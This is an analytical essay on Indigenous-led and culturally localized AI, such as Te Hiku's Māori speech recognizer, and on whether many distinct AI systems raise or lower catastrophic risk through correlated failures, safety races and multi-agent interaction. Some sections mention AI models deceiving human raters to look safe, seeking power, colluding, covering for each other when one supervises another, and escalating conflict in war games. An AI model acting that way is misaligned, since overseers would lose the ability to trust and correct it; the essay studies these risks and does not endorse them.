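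Abundant Intelligences has so far produced more ideas and meetings than working systems. The programme runs from March 2023 to February 2029 and is scheduled to focus mainly on technical challenges and prototypes in its last two years, so it is too early to call it a failure. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) describes student prototypes from a gathering that the programme supported. One of them, SAI Cheese for Health, uses an AI assistant to give oral health advice. It may be useful, but it sounds like a familiar kind of system with an Indigenous purpose. A separate proposal, Earth Friendly Computation, would put small, renewable-powered data centres on tribal land.

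### The case for and against technodiversity

| Project | Adoption | Different knowledge and purpose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recognizer | Yes: language specialists can stop a release | Different purpose and standard of error; same way of learning | Data, model and computer with Te Hiku |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | Intended, once the tribes are guardians | Different purpose; same way of learning | University for now; three tribes proposed |
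| Abundant Intelligences | Intended | Yes in theory; little built yet | Indigenous-led, with public money |

Te Hiku's recognizer is arguably the clearest practical case of technodiversity in AI, because people there adopt the technology, in Hui's sense, instead of adapting to it. A national model typically adds local data and perhaps a charter to a system that its developers judge by international benchmarks. Te Hiku changed the benchmark itself, using its staff's knowledge of dialects, the archive and the families in it to decide which errors matter, and that decision determined which model it released. Its purpose, which no large company shares, is to pass on the speech of a dying generation. It also trains on its own machine, which it bought at half price and keeps in a back room, according to *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

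One can also argue that Te Hiku's speech recognizer is not an example of technodiversity. It is a standard neural network that learns from labelled audio, built with Nvidia's toolkit for Nvidia's chips. When Te Hiku wanted better results, it moved from Mozilla's design to Nvidia's, so its technology became more like everyone else's. A company selling dictation software in Glasgow would also reject a version that garbled Scottish speech, but that would not be evidence of a separate cosmotechnics. On this view, Te Hiku has a good licence and unusually careful staff, and its recognizer resembles the software for typing Chinese, which let people keep using their language within a shared system.

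The two arguments mostly disagree about whether technical knowledge includes knowing what a machine should get right, or only how it learns. Te Hiku has added almost nothing to knowledge of how machines learn, but it has added knowledge of what the machine should get right, which OpenAI lacked. The broader definition seems fairer to engineering, where choosing the test is a large part of the work, but even under that definition the difference is much smaller than Hui hopes for. Sapignoli and Hudson write that Indigenous-led AI gradually changes existing infrastructure from inside, and is neither an alternative outside current technology nor a cultural modification within it.

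### Money, scale and who may decide

Speech recognizers are small, so the approach may not work for chatbots. In earlier work for a Waikato research project, Keegan concluded that an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much, and recommended adapting existing models through controlled access to Māori collections. He still hopes for separate language models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other tribes. But only about 71,000 people speak Māori to a high level, and splitting their writing by tribe would leave very little text for each model.

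The money also comes from outside. Te Hiku received seven years of state funding in 2020, so it will need a new source around 2027. Google funded Keegan's project with an unconditional gift, and a Wellington company donated a year of hosting. Outside funding has not compromised the projects so far, but a community that owns its data can still lose the staff and computers that make the data useful. Sapignoli and Hudson add that funders often make communities fit their plans to outside frameworks.

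Māori people also disagree about how much to keep apart from global technology companies. Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024) describes Māori partners who built a virtual elder, at least one of whom does not share the worry about big global models. Microsoft has an obvious interest in telling that story, but there are other examples. At the national *kapa haka* (performing arts) festival in 2025, a group performed a piece warning about AI that it had partly written with ChatGPT. Tukaki's *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (2026) reports that Google worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the state's Māori Language Commission, on the pronunciation of place names in its maps. A month later, Tukaki's *Māori-Led AI* (2026) announced a partnership to base AI on *tikanga*, or Māori custom.

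A state commission, a radio station, a tribe and an individual speaker can therefore all claim authority over the same language. CARE requires outsiders to respect a people's authority but does not specify which body holds it. If Waikato wanted to let Google use Katipa's voice in its maps and Raukawa refused, the tribes would need their own rule to settle the dispute.

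## Whether many culturally distinct AI systems raise or lower catastrophic risk

Suppose five communities follow Te Hiku's example and each builds its own AI system, but these systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 5% chance of a dangerous failure. If the failures are independent and one is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226,

or about 23%. If all five have to fail, the risk is

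0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. Five identical systems would fail together, so the risk would be 5% either way.

Whether diversity helps depends on the kind of catastrophe. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus and can ask five chatbots for help needs only one to comply. But when five systems each inspect a power grid's software, a flaw gets through only if all five miss it.

Real systems share some causes of failure but not all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared cause, such as a weakness in the training method, makes all five fail, while each system's total chance of failure stays at 5%.

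| What a catastrophe takes | Independent systems | Systems with a 1% shared cause | Identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 22.6% | 19.4% | 5% |
| Five failures | 0.00003% | 1% | 5% |

The shared cause makes five failures about 32,000 times more likely, but it reduces the risk that at least one system fails by only a seventh. A little similarity can therefore remove nearly all the protection that diversity offers against systems failing together, while leaving most of the risk that any one of them fails. These figures also assume that having several systems does not affect how often each one fails, which may be wrong if their developers are racing each other.

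### When models make the same mistakes

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a single shock could harm all of them, as one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. They proved that monoculture can cause harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants, and each can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking whose errors already affected the first firm's choice, whereas its own recruiter would judge the remaining applicants independently. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people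 on average if neither used it.

This is a loss of quality rather than a catastrophe, and it may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the hiring markets it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) expresses doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same person.

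How often different models fail together matters more for safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if the models' rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, since every firm used the same job description.

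If two systems fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true, with each model's verdict read from its internal states. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for models from different families. For systems that each fail 5% of the time, the lower correlation would cut the chance of a joint failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is still six times the 0.25% for independent systems.

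The benefit of pairing models from different families was even less clear in their data. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the models' internal states, the figure was slightly higher for different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%). When one model is used to check another, its accuracy probably matters more than its origin.

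Correlations between pairs do not determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all problems, and any two fail together on a quarter of them. All three might fail together on a quarter of the problems or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this directly with 67 models from 21 providers, including leading American and Chinese companies. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look like a shared failure. But Chen found higher rates of total failure on programming tasks (7.9%) and on science questions without answer options (12.7%). Some tasks seem to make all current models fail together, much as the shared cause does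 in the calculation.

### Different values, same weaknesses

None of these studies looked specifically at localized models, and getting a sum wrong is very different from escaping human control. They do show that separate companies and countries are not enough for independence. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested which shared components make systems fail the same people. They compared how often all the systems failed someone with how often this would happen by chance:

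H = P(all fail) / (P(1 fails) × P(2 fails) × … × P(k fails)).

Independent systems have an H of 1, and the five systems with a 1% shared cause have an H of about 32,000. In the experiments, sharing training data reliably raised H. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a simple classifier on top of the shared model made failures coincide more than fine-tuning the whole model did.

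Those models were much smaller than today's. If the results carry over, a national model made by retraining only the last layers of a foreign base model would inherit most of the base model's weaknesses. Training from scratch would help, but less so if the developer used much the same web text as everyone else. Some localized models also learn from answers that a foreign model wrote or graded, which can also spread weaknesses.

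Cultural differences among AI systems should reduce catastrophic risk when the danger comes from a model's values. A chatbot trained to respect authority might help a general who is planning a coup, while one trained to distrust officials might refuse. These differences should help much less when the danger comes from the learning method. If training rewards whatever human raters approve of, a model can learn to look safe to the raters without being safe, whatever the raters' culture.

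| Source of the failure | What would make failures independent | Whether localized models have it |
|---|---|---|
| Values that a dangerous user can exploit | Different value targets | Sometimes, though their answers may still be alike |
| Gaps or falsehoods in the training text | Different data | Partly |
| Rewards that a model can earn by deceiving raters | A different learning method | Hardly ever |
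| A flaw in chips or the software that runs them | Different suppliers | Rarely outside China |
| An owner who wants to use the system for harm | Different owners | Often |

This gives Hui's supporters an argument that he does not make himself. Systems based on different technical knowledge, the kind he wants most, would probably protect against shared failures better than systems that differ only in their values. However, a new learning method would be less tested, so its chance of failure might be well above 5%.

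### Checks on concentrated power

Diversity could also prevent one company, state or AI system from becoming too powerful for anyone to stop. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard this concentration of power as the fundamental risk, more than any particular AI's desire for power. They expect some systems to seek power, as some people do, and want institutions that can contain them.

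Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough time and information. Many moral disagreements have outlasted centuries of discussion. Societies hold together anyway because people share conventions, courts and legislatures, and a politician who loses a vote can accept the result without adopting the winners' values. They would therefore let communities shape the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They call this *polycentric governance*.

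Their account of how people live together is convincing, but human institutions may work partly because nobody is vastly more capable than everybody else. Courts might not be able to restrain an AI system that can outthink the judges. A balance of power between countries also doesn't protect people from their own governments. For example, five national AI systems could keep each other in check while each helps a dictator stay in office.

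Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Plex, an AI safety researcher, have debated whether a world with many powerful AI systems would be stable. Tang imagines local AI stewards that each serve only one community and have limited goals. Communities would first learn to control today's systems, such as video recommendation algorithms, and then use that experience to cooperate at larger scales.

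Plex doubts that limited systems would survive competition, because those that spend less on looking after people can grow faster. Suppose two systems start out equal. One increases its resources by 10% a month, and the other by 9% because it spends the difference on people. After ten years the first is

(1.10 / 1.09)¹²⁰ ≈ 3

times as large as the second, and after twenty years it is nine times as large. A penalty of more than one percentage point of growth would reverse the outcome. But somebody has to notice the violation and impose the penalty, and Plex thinks it is much cheaper to hide such behaviour than to detect it.

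Tang points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases such as Freon that damage the ozone layer. It set deadlines before substitutes were ready at scale, which pushed companies to develop them. Plex replies that the gases were fairly easy to give up, but that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. Both still want a stable system at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves room for different ways of life below.

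Plex seems right that good local behaviour will not protect people unless someone can restrain the strongest systems. Tang's plan is more useful on how to achieve that restraint, since countries that have never managed to govern a recommendation algorithm together are unlikely to begin by governing far more dangerous AI. Either way, a world with many culturally distinct AI systems would need at least one rule that applies to everyone.

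### Racing for the same prize

Developers may also take less care when there are more of them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this as a race in 2013. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The first team to finish wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team would mind if its rival won.

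Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up will cut its safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens at s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. The leader stays in front only if its own safety is at most Δ higher than that. So s₁ − (1 − e)s₁ = Δ, which gives

s₁ = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity doubles, the chance rises to 75%.

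Extra teams make this worse because they tend to shrink the lead. If the teams' abilities are drawn uniformly at random from a range of width μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

Cultural difference could increase or decrease enmity. A country has a strong reason to cut corners on safety if it expects a foreign winner to impose its way of life on others, and less reason if it trusts the winner to leave other societies alone. A credible commitment to technodiversity might therefore make a race safer, although the model assumes that one team wins everything, which has not been true of the chatbot market.

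This bears on Hui's hope that communities will renounce military technology instead of arming themselves to protect their technodiversity. He supports this hope in *Machine and Sovereignty* by describing war as a triumph of the "homogeneity of machines". He thinks that when everyone develops the same technology, they end up in a contest that can only lead to despair. In terms of the model, communities with different purposes would not be competing for the same prize.

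This is plausible for chatbots but much less so for weapons, because an army can invade a community that never entered the race. Hui follows Kant in hoping that trade will restrain states, since countries that depend on one another have reasons to regulate their own behaviour. But he also says that territorial conflicts arise when trade no longer suffices. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other, and governments now use the trade in AI chips to pressure other countries. A country with hostile neighbours would need some protection until those neighbours gave up the race.

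### When different systems meet

AI systems that are safe individually may still be dangerous when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may conflict, and systems that ought to compete or check each other may collude.

One of their experiments tested localization on a small scale. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so the danger came from combining them.

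Real cars can avoid this by following the rules of the country they are in. It is less obvious whose rules apply when a Korean and an American system negotiate online, or when two navies' systems meet in international waters. Systems that can communicate could often agree on a rule first, but not if they have only a fraction of a second.

Giving everyone the same AI system would not guarantee peace. Hammond and colleagues describe war games in which AI agents ran eight fictional countries, with the same language model playing every country in each game. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start.

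Similarity may still make cooperation easier. Suppose two systems each choose whether to cooperate or attack. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If a system assigns probability q to the other making the same choice, it expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from attacking. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one system's choice does not cause the other's. If AI systems reason this way, copies of one model would cooperate more easily than culturally distinct models would.

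Similar AI systems would also find it easier to collude. German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 28% where two stations shared a local market, apparently because the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. Similar systems might also cover for each other when people rely on one to supervise another. Diversity probably raises the risk of conflict and lowers the risk of collusion, but nobody has measured which effect is larger. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, called interactions between AI systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk.

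### Common limits that leave values open

If anyone can choose which of five systems to misuse, overall safety is only as good as the worst one:

S = min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅).

Four countries gain little from AI systems that refuse 99% of dangerous requests if a fifth country's system refuses only 60%. This is the strongest reason for international standards, but they are hard to write without also imposing one society's values.

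One option, proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, is a minimum standard of behavior for all models, with wide room for legitimate differences in values above it. A difference is legitimate if no external benchmark shows that one side is right, and if a model can adopt either side while remaining accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Advice to the eldest child with a job offer abroad could then differ between Korea and the United States, but neither model could lie about the parents' health. The lawfulness requirement is the weak point, because a government can write its own values into law, as China has done for chatbots.

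Another option is to regulate dangerous capabilities but not ordinary conversation. Countries could agree to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, to protect the most powerful models from theft, and to report serious accidents. They would not need to agree about religion or the family. Leibo and colleagues warn that even a goal as widely shared as preventing human extinction raises questions of value once governments must decide which sacrifices are acceptable and who makes them. Countries may also hesitate to act first, or benefit from other countries' caution while doing little themselves.

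Capability limits could also hurt the communities that want technodiversity. Most governments that support a national model start from open weights. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a treaty against publishing those of very capable models would remove one route to misuse, but it would also make small communities more dependent on the few companies that could still run such models. A fairer treaty might restrict only models well above the capability needed to translate documents or transcribe speech, and guarantee poorer countries access to the restricted models.

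Countries could adopt the same limits but keep separate inspectors. If five teams examine a new model and any one of them can block its release, a dangerous model gets through only if all five miss the problem. Diversity helps most in this situation, provided the teams use different methods, because teams running the same test would miss the same problems.
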